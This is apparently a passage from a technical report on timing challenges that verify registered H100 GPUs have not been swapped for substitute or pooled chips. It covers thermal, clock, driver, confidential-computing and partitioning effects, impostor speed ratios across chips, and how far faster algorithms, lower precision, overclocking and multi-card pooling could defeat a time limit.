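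A long run can reveal problems that a short one misses, as happened on EPFL's cluster. Richart and colleagues ran their benchmark 40 times on each four-GPU server, once with pauses for cooling and once without. Healthy servers sustained about 189 trillion operations per second throughout, but several others slowed down after two or three runs without a pause. A run takes about 36 seconds at the healthy speed, so the problem took a minute or two of computing to appear. The vendor traced it to defective thermal pads, the soft sheets that carry heat away from the chip, and the servers recovered after it replaced them.

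Data centre operators want to find such faults, but a verifier doesn't need to. A chip with a bad thermal pad is still genuine, and a test that ends before the chip overheats will correctly pass it.

The effect of the cooling system also depends on how long and how hard the chips work. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour stress test on two servers with eight H100s each. The liquid-cooled chips stayed between 41 and 50°C and averaged 54 trillion operations per second. The air-cooled chips reached 54 to 72°C and averaged 46 trillion, so the same work would take them 1.17 times as long. With only one server of each kind, part of this gap could come from chance differences between the chips. When the same servers trained AI models, the liquid-cooled one was at least as fast, but its clear advantage was lower power use.

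*ClusterBench* covers far more chips and suggests a smaller effect. On 304 air-cooled A100s, Ujeniya and colleagues found that hotter chips multiplied matrices more slowly, but the total variation was under 5%. On 384 water-cooled H100s, temperature was unrelated to speed, although these chips also hit their power limit.

In air-cooled servers, a GPU's slot also affects its temperature and speed. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that in H200 servers with front-to-back airflow, the rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter than the front ones, throttled more, and stayed hotter throughout training. In *Lit Silicon*, the fastest of four GPUs in one server had a clock speed about 6% higher than the slowest, and hotter chips were generally slower.

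Neither the verifier nor the operator can quickly change the cooling, but the verifier can reduce the effect of heat by keeping the run short. This also saves chip time, since a ten-minute test of 10,000 chips uses about 1,670 chip-hours and a 20-second test uses about 56. Heat can still affect a short run, because a chip that was busy just before the test will already be hot when it begins.

The run can also be too short. *What Irregularity Costs* describes a delay of roughly 130 microseconds before the host computer notices that the GPU has finished, which is 13% of a one-millisecond task but only about 0.01% of a one-second task. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) also finds that run times can be noisier for short programs, because fixed overheads make up more of the total.

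Changing the clock speed also causes a delay. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), a change takes an average of 8.4 milliseconds on an A100, 32 on a GH200 (an H100-generation GPU packaged with a CPU) and 121 on a V100, but individual changes can take seconds.

A warm-up before the timed part deals with most of this. *CUDA-L2* (2025) attributes extra variation to idle gaps, because a GPU that has cooled down runs the next task too fast at first and then throttles. Tao and colleagues avoided such gaps by loading each chip for eight seconds and then measuring for 1.5 seconds without a pause. A verifier also can't mix short and sustained measurements. In their results, one multiplication method took 28.9% longer than another in short runs, but only about 6% longer under sustained load.

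### Clock settings

Even on one card, clock speed typically varies by 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart, according to Chu and Li (2026) in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*. To compare two versions of a program fairly, they first load the card for a second or two, find the clock speed it can sustain, and lock the clock there. One second of warm-up is probably enough for the clock to respond to the load, but the 240-second tests suggest that temperature needs much longer.

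Locking the clock makes laboratory measurements easier to repeat, but it doesn't widen the gap between the slowest genuine chip and the best impostor. Suppose the median genuine chip takes 1 second, the slowest takes 1.08, and the best impostor takes 1.40. If every operator locks the clock at a speed that even the slowest chip can hold, the faster chips slow down and all the genuine chips take 1.08 seconds. The time limit still has to lie between 1.08 and 1.40 seconds.

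A clock lock left on by mistake can make a genuine chip run much slower. Nvidia's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, locks the clock while it measures a program. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the tool holds a GB200 at 1.094 GHz, when the chip can reach 2.062 GHz, and that the tested programs take 1.82 to 1.84 times as long. No sensible time limit could allow for that, so the rules should require operators to remove clock locks and close profiling tools.

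The verifier also shouldn't calculate the expected time from a data sheet. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* found that most GPUs ran 5–16% above their specified boost clock, which is a guaranteed minimum. Heavy matrix multiplication can push the clock below that figure. Memory bandwidth matched the specification closely, because the memory clock has no boost.

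### Libraries, drivers and partitions

Two programs can do the same multiplication on the same chip at quite different speeds. *CUDA-L2* reports that matrix multiplication programs tuned by an AI system ran on average 22% faster than the standard multiplication command in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, and 11.4% faster than the best automatically tuned version of Nvidia's library. If each operator chose their own library, the time limit would have to allow for the slowest choice.

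To keep the software the same across tests, the verifier supplies a fixed image containing the compiled program and its libraries, and every operator runs the same copy. *ClusterBench* does this and also records the state of each machine before a test. The image should contain the fastest program the verifier can get, because an impostor's operator is free to use better software, which would put the genuine chips at a disadvantage.

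The driver, which connects the GPU to the operating system, is harder to hold constant because other work on the machine depends on it. EPFL moved to a newer operating system and driver between its two campaigns, and its 700-watt result rose by 3%. The vendor also replaced the faulty thermal pads in that period, so it isn't clear how much the driver contributed. A verifier can publish a list of accepted driver versions and time reference chips on each new version before adding it.

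Memory error correction, which repairs flipped bits, affects performance mainly on cheaper cards. The high-bandwidth memory of chips such as the A100 and H100 has dedicated room for the check bits, so correction takes up almost no capacity or bandwidth. Cards with ordinary graphics memory, such as the L40, store the check bits among the data and lose some of both. The test rules can fix this setting, and the verifier should use the same setting when calibrating.

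Partitioning has a far larger effect. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one GPU into as many as seven isolated parts. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) found that the smallest part of a Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) has 16 of the 132 processing units. On a GH200, the smallest part can have as little as 0.5 of the 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to *C2CServe* (2026). Such a part would take about eight times as long as the whole chip. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) reports that switching the feature on slows the GPU slightly even if one partition covers all of it. Operators should switch the feature off for the test.

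### Confidential-computing mode

A verifier who wants a signed report and a timed answer from the same chip will probably test in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the host computer. Measured slowdowns from this mode range from none to a factor of 2.4, depending mostly on how often a program uses the encrypted link.

Work that stays inside the chip hardly slows down. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Their memory test ran at 91.2%, which would make a bandwidth challenge take 1.10 times as long, though they call the drop modest. These are single measurements. The link to the host slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

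Confidential computing also slows work that is submitted in many small pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the mode adds about 12 microseconds to each submission from the host to a B200. Their test program made about 181 submissions per step and took 2.41 times as long as it did with the mode off. When they packed the whole step into one submission, it took 1.04 times as long.

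Both pairs of authors work for companies in the confidential-computing business, so they have a reason to present the overhead as avoidable. But their findings agree, and there is a good technical explanation for them. The mode protects the chip's own memory by controlling access to it, so the chip doesn't have to encrypt each byte it reads.

Running a language model uses the link constantly, which is probably why studies of that workload on the H100 found larger performance losses. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5–20.2%. A challenge receives a short random number and returns a short hash, so it can avoid nearly all of this loss by submitting its work in one package.

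Asad and Grunseid also found that earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state in this mode. One early test showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, and they rebooted the machine between runs from then on. The mode also makes one of the GPU's standard timing functions unreliable, but a verifier who uses their own clock doesn't need it.

### Conditions and procedure

The table gives each slowdown as a ratio of times, so that it is comparable with the slow-tail factor.

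| Setting | Slowdown of a genuine chip | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power cap of 500 W instead of 700 W | about 1.21 for matrix multiplication; little or none for memory bandwidth | Restore the maker's limit, or declare the cap |
| Power cap of 300 W or less | much larger for matrix multiplication; the H200 also loses bandwidth | Do not accept |
| Random data instead of constant data or zeros | 1.04 on an A100; up to 1.27 on a B300, or 1.64 for grouped products | Calibrate with the challenge's own kind of data |
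| Air instead of liquid cooling | 1.17 after two hours of full load; less in ordinary use | Keep the run short and allow a few percent |
| Hot slot in a server | about 1.06 | Allow for it |
| Clock locked by a profiling tool | 1.82–1.84 | Remove locks before the test |
| Slower matrix library | 1.11–1.22 | Supply a fixed software image |
| New driver version | unclear, probably small | Accept listed versions only |
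| Memory error correction | almost none with high-bandwidth memory; some loss with graphics memory | Fix the setting |
| Smallest partition of a GPU | about 8 | Switch partitioning off |
| Confidential-computing mode | 1.00 for matrix multiplication; 1.10 for memory bandwidth; up to 2.41 with many small submissions | Calibrate in the same mode and submit the work in one package |

Most of the large slowdowns disappear under rules that take an operator a few minutes to follow. Heat and declared power caps are the main ones that still need room in the time limit. A workable procedure has five steps:

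1. The operator stops all other work on the chip, restarts the machine, switches off partitioning, removes any clock lock, and sets the power limit to the maker's value or the agreed cap.
2. The operator starts the verifier's software image. It logs the driver version, power cap, clock speed and temperature. The operator controls the machine and could falsify this log, so it can help explain a late answer but shouldn't excuse one.
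3. The chip warms up for about ten seconds on multiplications of the same size and kind as the challenge. This gives an impostor no head start, because the random number hasn't arrived yet.
4. The verifier sends the random number while the warm-up is still running, and the chip switches to the challenge without a pause. The timed part should last between one and ten seconds, long enough to make fixed delays negligible and too short for most cooling problems to develop.
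5. The verifier runs the same procedure on reference chips of the same model to find the median time, and repeats this whenever the image or the list of accepted drivers changes.

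## Estimating the speed of a single substitute chip

Under fixed conditions, the slow-tail factor for healthy chips is roughly 1.05 to 1.15, and a time limit can work only if the impostor ratio, r, is larger than that factor. Makers' data sheets can provide a first estimate of r. The genuine chip in this estimate is the H100 SXM, the main version of the H100.

### From a data sheet to a ratio

If R is the number of operations that a chip completes per second, the impostor ratio for a fixed task is

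r = R_genuine / R_impostor.

For a task that depends on memory bandwidth, R is that bandwidth in bytes per second. The H100 SXM does 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS), and Nvidia lists 312 TFLOPS for the older A100, so the ratio r is 989/312 = 3.17.

The most prominent speed on a data sheet can be twice the usable speed. Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOPS, which assumes sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. The verifier's random matrices have no such pattern, so the usable ("dense") rate is half as high. AMD lists a dense rate of 1,307 TFLOPS for its MI300X. Dividing 1,979 by 1,307 gives r = 1.51, which would wrongly suggest that the MI300X is easy to exclude. Using the H100's dense rate gives r = 0.76, so the MI300X is actually faster.

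For some chips, the sources give figures only for a larger system. Nvidia lists 36,000 sparse TFLOPS for eight B200s, or 2,250 dense TFLOPS each, and Nvidia (2026) gives 1,440 gigabytes of memory and 64 terabytes per second for the same number of chips. Huawei lists 31,100 TFLOPS for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips, or 486 each. The figures for the H20, a reduced H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The remaining figures come from Nvidia's sheets for the H100 PCIe, the H200 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

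| Chip | Dense 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Clock (GHz) | r for arithmetic | r for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 2.0 | 80 | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 | – | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | – | 3.2 | 1.64 |
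| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 180 | – | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 1.79 | 32 | 2.41 | 4.7 | 1.87 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 5.3 | 192 | 2.10 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Ascend 950DT | 486 | 4.0 | 96 | – | 2.0 | 0.84 |

A dash means the source gives no clock speed. The H100's 1.83 GHz comes from Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware. It applies to low-precision matrix work, and other work can run at 1.98 GHz. The figure for the PCIe card follows from its arithmetic rate and its smaller number of processing units.

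Substitute chips are also binned, so the verifier has to plan for the best grade. Lockwood lists three grades of the 950DT, the best of which reaches 547 TFLOPS and has 144 gigabytes of memory. Planning for that grade lowers r for arithmetic from 2.0 to 1.8.

### Why peak rates mislead

The rates on a data sheet are theoretical maxima, and chips fall short of them by different amounts. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports that the B200 sustains 1,100 to 1,400 of its rated 2,250 TFLOPS. Memory bandwidth comes closer to its rating, at 6.8 to 7.1 of 8.0 terabytes per second on the B200 and about 4.2 of 4.8 on the H200. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) reports a measured 1.49 of 1.79 terabytes per second on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same rated bandwidth as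 the RTX 5090.

The B200's arithmetic figure may be too low. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also report a measured time of 4.10 milliseconds for multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. That takes 2 × 16,384³, or about 8.8 trillion, operations, so the chip ran at roughly 2,150 TFLOPS. If the entries were 16-bit numbers, which the example does not specify, that is 95% of the chip's peak.

An impostor's operator has a strong incentive to run it near its peak speed, so the cautious choice is to use measured speeds for the genuine chips and peak speeds for the impostor. If the H100 sustains 80% of its peak and the A100 could reach its full peak, the speed ratio r falls from 3.17 to 2.54. Timing an A100 would probably give a higher r, but that result would apply only to the software the verifier tried.

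### Four chips in place of an H100

The **B200** has more than twice the H100's arithmetic rate, bandwidth and memory, so no limit on any of these can exclude it. Even at the lowest measured rate, 1,100 TFLOPS, r would be at most 0.90. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs evidence other than speed, such as the map of read delays that Alpay and Alpay propose. They found the map very stable on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 between repeated maps. However, it still depends on a cooperative host.

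**H200.** Lockwood describes the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory. The two chips have the same peak arithmetic rate, so r = 1.00, and a time limit that passes the slowest H100s also passes the typical H200. At the same power cap the H200 is slightly slower, but the difference is smaller than the variation among H100s. A bandwidth challenge is even less able to exclude the H200, because its faster memory gives r = 0.70.

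**H20.** The H20's speed relative to an H100 depends on the task. It takes 6.7 times as long to compute a 16-bit matrix product, but only 84% as long to finish a task limited by memory bandwidth. It was only 28% slower in the synthetic benchmark that Wccftech reports, which implies r = 1.39, so that benchmark probably made little use of the tensor cores.

The H20's arithmetic ratio of 6.7 may be too high. The chip has 41% fewer cores than the H100, so it should still reach about 580 TFLOPS if each core worked at the H100's rate. It is rated at 148, so Nvidia must have slowed the tensor cores as well as removing some. Nvidia could confirm whether that restriction is permanent in the silicon. If it is, 6.7 is a sound figure. If it depends on firmware that someone could alter, the verifier should plan for a ratio of 989/580 = 1.7.

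The **RTX 5090**, a gaming card, has a much higher clock than the H100 and is faster at arithmetic that doesn't use the tensor cores. Nvidia rates it at 105 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, against 67 for the H100, so r = 0.64. A challenge built from ordinary instructions would therefore let the card through. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* lists its launch price as $1,999. For this card, a 16-bit tensor-core challenge gives r = 4.7.

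Memory capacity separates the H100 from the RTX 5090 even better. Suppose the verifier has the operator store 75 gigabytes of random data, then sends a challenge that requires reading all of it. The H100 needs 75/3,350 = 0.022 seconds. The RTX 5090 can hold only 32 gigabytes and has to fetch the other 43 over its link to the host at about 64 gigabytes per second, which takes 0.67 seconds, so r is about 30. But this test works only against chips that can't hold all the data, and every other chip in the table has at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

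### Better software on the substitute

The operator of a substitute chip can run any program that produces an acceptable answer, so the verifier has to know how much time a better algorithm could save.

#### Fewer multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two matrices is to cut each into four blocks and compute eight products of blocks. Strassen's algorithm gets the same result from seven products and some extra additions, which could save up to an eighth of the time. Applying it twice takes 49 products instead of 64. For a long time, the extra additions and the memory traffic they cause offset most of the time saved on real hardware.

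That is no longer true on every chip. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates programs for many such algorithms and picks the best one for each chip and matrix shape. On A100s, H20s and several ordinary processors, it was 7.6% to 17.9% faster than standard libraries. In most cases it exceeded the chip's theoretical peak, counting the operations that the ordinary method would have needed, so the data-sheet peak is not a safe upper bound on an impostor's speed.

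The genuine H100 seems to gain much less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) timed half-size products of 8-bit integers on an H100 SXM, and eight of them took 1.10 to 1.13 times as long as the full product. Seven would take 96% to 99% as long, before any additions, so using seven would save almost no time. The saving might be greater for larger matrices. The H20 may gain more partly because it has far more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so the additions take relatively little time. It performs 37 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, while the H100 performs 295. Until someone tests this on challenge-sized matrices, the verifier should assume a speed-up of 1.18 times for impostors and none for the genuine chip.

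#### Lower precision

Halving the number of bits per entry usually doubles the arithmetic rate. If the verifier specifies 16-bit entries but the operator uses 8-bit arithmetic undetected, the 950DT reaches 919 TFLOPS and its r falls from 2.0 to 1.08. The RTX 5090 can reach 838 TFLOPS, for an r of 1.18. At 4 bits, both chips would be faster than an H100 working at 16 bits, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* confirms that the H100 has no 4-bit tensor cores. The speed gap between 8 and 16 bits is also widening. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) puts it at a factor of 4.4 on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

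A reasonably strict check prevents this. Rounding a number to the usual 16-bit format changes it by at most 0.05%, while rounding to a common 8-bit format changes it by up to 6%. In a product of random matrices, the errors grow about as fast as the entries, so the 8-bit result stays a few percent off. A tolerance of half a percent would accept 16-bit results and reject 8-bit results. Subtler shortcuts cause smaller errors. For example, the RTX 5090 runs twice as fast if it keeps its running sums in 16 bits instead of 32. The verifier should therefore set the tolerance only slightly above the error that genuine chips make.

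#### Emulated double precision

Double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic looks like an excellent way to exclude gaming and workstation cards. The H100's tensor cores reach 67 TFLOPS in double precision and the RTX PRO 6000 reaches only 1.85, so r appears to be 36.

But a program can assemble a double-precision product from several low-precision ones, using the Ozaki scheme. In *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (2025), matching ordinary double-precision accuracy took 14 to 17 products of 8-bit integers. The RTX PRO 6000 is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its double-precision ceiling with 14 products is 1,000/14 = 71 TFLOPS. At that speed, the apparent r of 36 could fall to 0.94.

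This takes no special expertise, since Nvidia's standard library has offered such emulation as an option since CUDA 13.0 Update 2, according to *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026). The genuine chip can use it too, so the H100's ceiling would be 1,979/14 = 141 TFLOPS, which brings r back up to about 2. The challenge is then in effect a test of 8-bit arithmetic, which the verifier could have tested directly.

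Emulation also speeds up double-precision arithmetic on Nvidia's newest chips, which have few double-precision circuits. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) calculates a maximum of 135 TFLOPS for the GB300 with emulation, compared with about 1.4 without it. Nobody has yet measured that speed on a real chip, but a verifier can't assume the calculation is wrong.

#### What exact answers prevent

A tolerance check can't catch good emulation, because the emulated result is as accurate as the original. Requiring the results to match bit for bit would catch it, but the verifier would have to repeat the whole calculation in the same order on a reference chip.

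Integer challenges avoid this problem because each integer product has one right answer. The verifier can check it with little computation, using Freivalds' algorithm without any error tolerance, so any shortcut that loses precision fails. Faster methods that are exact still pass, including Strassen's algorithm, which *Beyond Accuracy* found gives the same bits as the ordinary method. The verifier should therefore still allow for a speed-up by a factor of 1.18.

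### An allowance for overclocking

An operator can also run a chip above its rated clock. The power limit caps the gain, because a higher clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the clock, so a clock 10% higher takes 1.33 times the power and one 25% higher takes 1.95 times.

Some GPUs already exceed their specified boost clock by 16%. An allowance of 1.25 for arithmetic covers this plus another 8%, which seems generous for a chip already at its power limit. For memory bandwidth, 1.10 is probably enough. These allowances are judgements, and the verifier should raise them if tests on real hardware show that chips can exceed them.

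For the slower chips, the table divides the arithmetic ratio by 1.18 × 1.25 = 1.475 to allow for algorithms and overclocking. The last column also assumes that genuine H100s sustain only 80% of their peak.

| Impostor | r from data sheets | r with both allowances | r if the H100 also sustains only 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 1.31 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Ascend 950DT, best grade | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
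| A100 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| H20 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

With a slow-tail factor of 1.15, the A100, RTX 5090 and H20 leave a positive margin even in the last column, but the H100 PCIe does not once the allowances are applied. The Ascend is doubtful because it would need a heavy overclock, a well-tuned fast algorithm and full use of its peak rate to match the H100's speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also thinks Huawei's immature software makes its chips slower in practice than on paper. Timing a few real 950DTs would be more useful than refining the allowances.

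### Each new generation removes a margin

Nvidia's flagship chips went from 312 TFLOPS with the A100 to 989 with the H100, 2,250 with the B200 and 4,000 with Rubin, which is now ramping up to full production. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran put the interval between new architectures at 18 to 24 months. A Rubin chip substituting for an H100 has r = 0.25 for arithmetic and 0.15 for bandwidth. A verifier who registers B200s today already faces a Rubin impostor with r = 0.56 for arithmetic.

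Other makers' chips are also passing the H100. AMD's MI300X passed it in rated speed in 2023, and AMD rates the newer MI350X at about 2,300 TFLOPS. Huawei plans to release the first version of its Ascend 960 in early 2027. Huawei originally said the 960 would have twice the computing power of the 950. If that holds for 16-bit work, the best grade would reach about 1,090 TFLOPS and r would fall to 0.90. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, but that lag doesn't help a verifier of H100s, which began shipping in 2022.

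Gaming cards are catching up with the H100 more slowly. The H100 does arithmetic 13.9 times as fast as the RTX 3090, 6.0 times as fast as the 4090 and 4.7 times as fast as the 5090, which are the last three top models.

The one exception to the trend seems to be 8-bit integer arithmetic, whose circuits Nvidia has cut back in its newest chips to make room for very low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's figures imply about 190 trillion dense operations per second for a B300, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so an 8-bit integer challenge appears to give r = 10.6 against a newer chip.

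That ratio is misleading too. Every 8-bit integer fits exactly in a 16-bit floating-point number, and the running sums stay exact for about a thousand terms at a time, so the verifier must assume that a B300 could use its 16-bit circuits. These run at 2,250 TFLOPS, which gives r = 0.88 before counting the time needed to combine the partial sums. That extra time might slow the B300 to around the H100's speed, but it is a weak basis for a time limit.

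The verifier has to recompute r whenever a faster chip goes on sale. If the genuine chip is an older model, the timed test will eventually exclude only old or cheap hardware.

### Whether an equal or better substitute matters

A natural objection is that this matters little, because a smuggler who leaves a B200 behind to move an H100 gives up the better chip.

A faster chip might answer for several missing ones, even if the verifier challenges them all at once. With a time limit L, one impostor can answer n challenges in turn as long as n × r ≤ L. At L = 1.15, a B200 could answer for two H100s and a Rubin chip for four. But since r = R_genuine/R_impostor, the same condition gives

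n × R_genuine ≤ L × R_impostor.

The missing chips' combined arithmetic rate can exceed the impostor's by at most 15%. When the impostor is a B200, the smuggler gives up 2,250 TFLOPS to free 1,979. The reply is therefore sound for the resource that the challenge tests, as long as the impostor stays occupied.

A timed test fails when it measures the wrong resource. An H20 has more bandwidth than an H100, so it passes a bandwidth challenge meant for an H100. A smuggler could therefore leave an H20, with 148 TFLOPS, in place of an H100 with 989. Wccftech reports that an H20 costs around $12,000, which is about eleven months' rent for an H100 at the $1.55 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for specialist cloud companies. The Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI assumes will cost about $20,000, also has more bandwidth than the H100.

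Smuggling out a registered H100 could be profitable even if the chip left in its place is equally fast, because a restricted chip is worth more where buyers can't get it legally. Such a substitute may be easy to obtain at the declared site if it is a chip that no verifier tracks, such as a Huawei chip or an H100 sold before registration began.

The reply also assumes that the impostor stays idle between tests, but a test occupies it for only about 20 seconds, including the warm-up. At SemiAnalysis's retail rate of $1.78 an hour, renting an H100 for a full hour each day would cost about $650 a year, compared with $15,600 for renting it continuously. The operator can forward the challenge, so the rented chip doesn't have to be nearby. The operator also gets a few minutes' notice from the preparation before a test.

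Surprise tests would make renting a substitute by the hour impractical, but an operator who owns an untracked chip could still use it for ordinary work and interrupt that work when a challenge arrives. Ten tests a day would take up 0.2% of the chip's time. To make the substitution costly, the verifier would have to register the substitute too and challenge both chips at once.

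## Estimating the speed of pooled weaker chips

An RTX 5090 takes 4.7 times as long as an H100 to compute a 16-bit matrix product, so a time limit of 1.15 times the H100's median easily excludes it. But the operator could split the challenge across several cards. Five RTX 5090s that split the work perfectly would finish in 94% of the H100's time and pass. Whether they can split it that well depends mostly on how much data they have to exchange.

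### A formula for the pool's time

A simple estimate of a pool's time is

T_pool = W / (k × R) + D / B + T_sync,

where W is the number of operations in the task, k is the number of chips, R is the rate of each chip, D is the data each chip has to exchange with the others, B is the speed of its link, and T_sync is the time the chips spend waiting for one another. Dividing T_pool by the median genuine time gives the pool's impostor ratio.

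The arithmetic term, W/(k × R), dominates when the chips can work alone for long stretches. If the pool mixes different cards, the sum of their rates replaces k × R, as long as the faster cards get larger shares of the work. The verifier should assume that the operator divides the work this way.

The exchange term, D/B, dominates when the chips repeatedly depend on each other's results. A chip can often calculate with the data it already has while more arrives, so in the best case for the pool, the exchange adds time only if it takes longer than the arithmetic. A cautious verifier therefore uses the larger of the two terms instead of their sum.

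The more often the chips have to wait for one another, the more time they lose. A transfer between two gaming cards takes about 10 microseconds when it has to pass through the host computer. One such transfer at the end of a 0.07-second task adds a negligible delay, but 10,000 in a row add 0.1 seconds. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's model of GPU running times adds a fixed delay for each extra GPU, fitted to measurements.

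When exchange and waiting are both negligible, the pool's r is simply the single card's r divided by k.

### A matrix product that pools almost perfectly

Suppose the challenge is to multiply two n × n matrices with n = 32,768. This takes 2n³, or about 7.0 × 10¹³, operations, which an H100 can do in 0.071 seconds at its peak rate of 989 TFLOPS. Five RTX 5090s at 210 TFLOPS each need 0.067 seconds for the arithmetic.

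Each matrix takes up 2.1 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, but every card in a pool can generate its own inputs from the seed, the verifier's short random number. If each of the five cards computes a fifth of the product's rows, it needs a fifth of the first matrix and all of the second, about 2.6 gigabytes. Writing that to memory takes 1.4 milliseconds, about as long as the H100 needs to write both full matrices.

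The final hash doesn't require the cards to exchange much data either. Hashing 2.1 gigabytes in one sequence would take even the genuine chip much longer than the multiplication, so a practical challenge hashes many pieces separately and then combines the results. Each card in a pool can therefore hash its own rows and pass on a few bytes.

The total is therefore close to 0.067 seconds, and r = 0.94. Four cards would take 0.084 seconds (r = 1.18) and narrowly miss the limit. With the earlier allowances for faster algorithms and overclocking, three cards would be enough in theory (r = 1.07). The cards could even be in different cities, since a 20-millisecond round trip adds only 2% to a one-second challenge.

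Monfared and colleagues say their seeded matrix challenge has very high resistance to outsourcing, but in their comparison table they rate the difficulty of outsourcing it as medium. The medium rating seems more accurate. They base the stronger claim on how hard it is to match tensor cores with ordinary processors, special-purpose chips or remote clusters, but gaming cards have tensor cores too. In the same table, they rate the difficulty of outsourcing the hashing puzzle as high, though it pools just as easily because it consists of many independent guesses.

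### When the cards have to exchange data

The time chips take to exchange data depends on the link between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, as 300 gigabytes per second on the V100, 600 on the A100, 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on the B200. It lists 32 for PCIe, the ordinary slot connection. In one direction, the H100's NVLink is about 14 times faster than PCIe. The guide gives a ratio of 28 because it compares NVLink's total for both directions with PCIe's figure for one.

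Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 have to use PCIe. In practice, a full-width slot carries 12 to 13 gigabytes per second in version 3.0 and about 25 in version 4.0, according to a user in *Low P2P GPU bandwidth performance between GeForce GPUs*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The RTX 5090 uses version 5.0, which is twice as fast as 4.0, so about 50 gigabytes per second is a reasonable estimate.

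Nvidia also doesn't support direct transfers between these cards, according to a reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, so the data has to go through the host's memory. This may not slow a pool down much. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user with a modified driver ran a language model across two cards and found the direct route only about 2.7% faster than the one through the host, in a single timed comparison.

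#### The minimum exchange for a matrix product

Without a seed, a pool can't avoid exchanging data. Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds*, consider k chips that start with one copy of the two input matrices spread among them, end with one copy of the product, and share the work evenly. They prove that some chip then has to exchange at least

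3n² / k^(2/3) − 3n² / k

numbers with the others.

The bound comes from treating the n³ multiplications as points in a cube, with one matrix on each of three faces. A chip that does 1/k of the multiplications needs every matrix entry that its points project onto. These projections are smallest when the points form a smaller cube, and each then covers n²/k^(2/3) entries. The chip's own share of the three matrices is 3n²/k entries, so it has to exchange the rest. Al Daas and colleagues show that a known algorithm needs exactly this much exchange, so no higher bound is possible.

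For five cards and n = 32,768, the minimum is 0.91 gigabytes, which takes 0.018 seconds to transfer at 50 gigabytes per second. Adding this to the arithmetic time raises r from 0.94 to 1.20. If the cards calculate while the data arrives, r could stay at 0.94.

The bound doesn't apply to a seeded challenge, because each card can generate the inputs from the seed instead of receiving them from other cards. The verifier can make it apply by using the results of earlier products as inputs to later ones, but both inputs must be earlier results. If each round instead multiplies the previous result by a new matrix from the seed, a card that holds a fifth of the rows can keep working on those rows without any data from the other cards.

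The matrices also have to be fairly small, because the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data exchanged grows only with n². At n = 4,096, an H100 computes a product in 0.14 milliseconds. The five cards need at least 0.29 milliseconds just to exchange data, so r is at least 2.1. A long chain of small products is much harder to pool than one huge product. The H100 is somewhat less efficient on small matrices, which would reduce this advantage.

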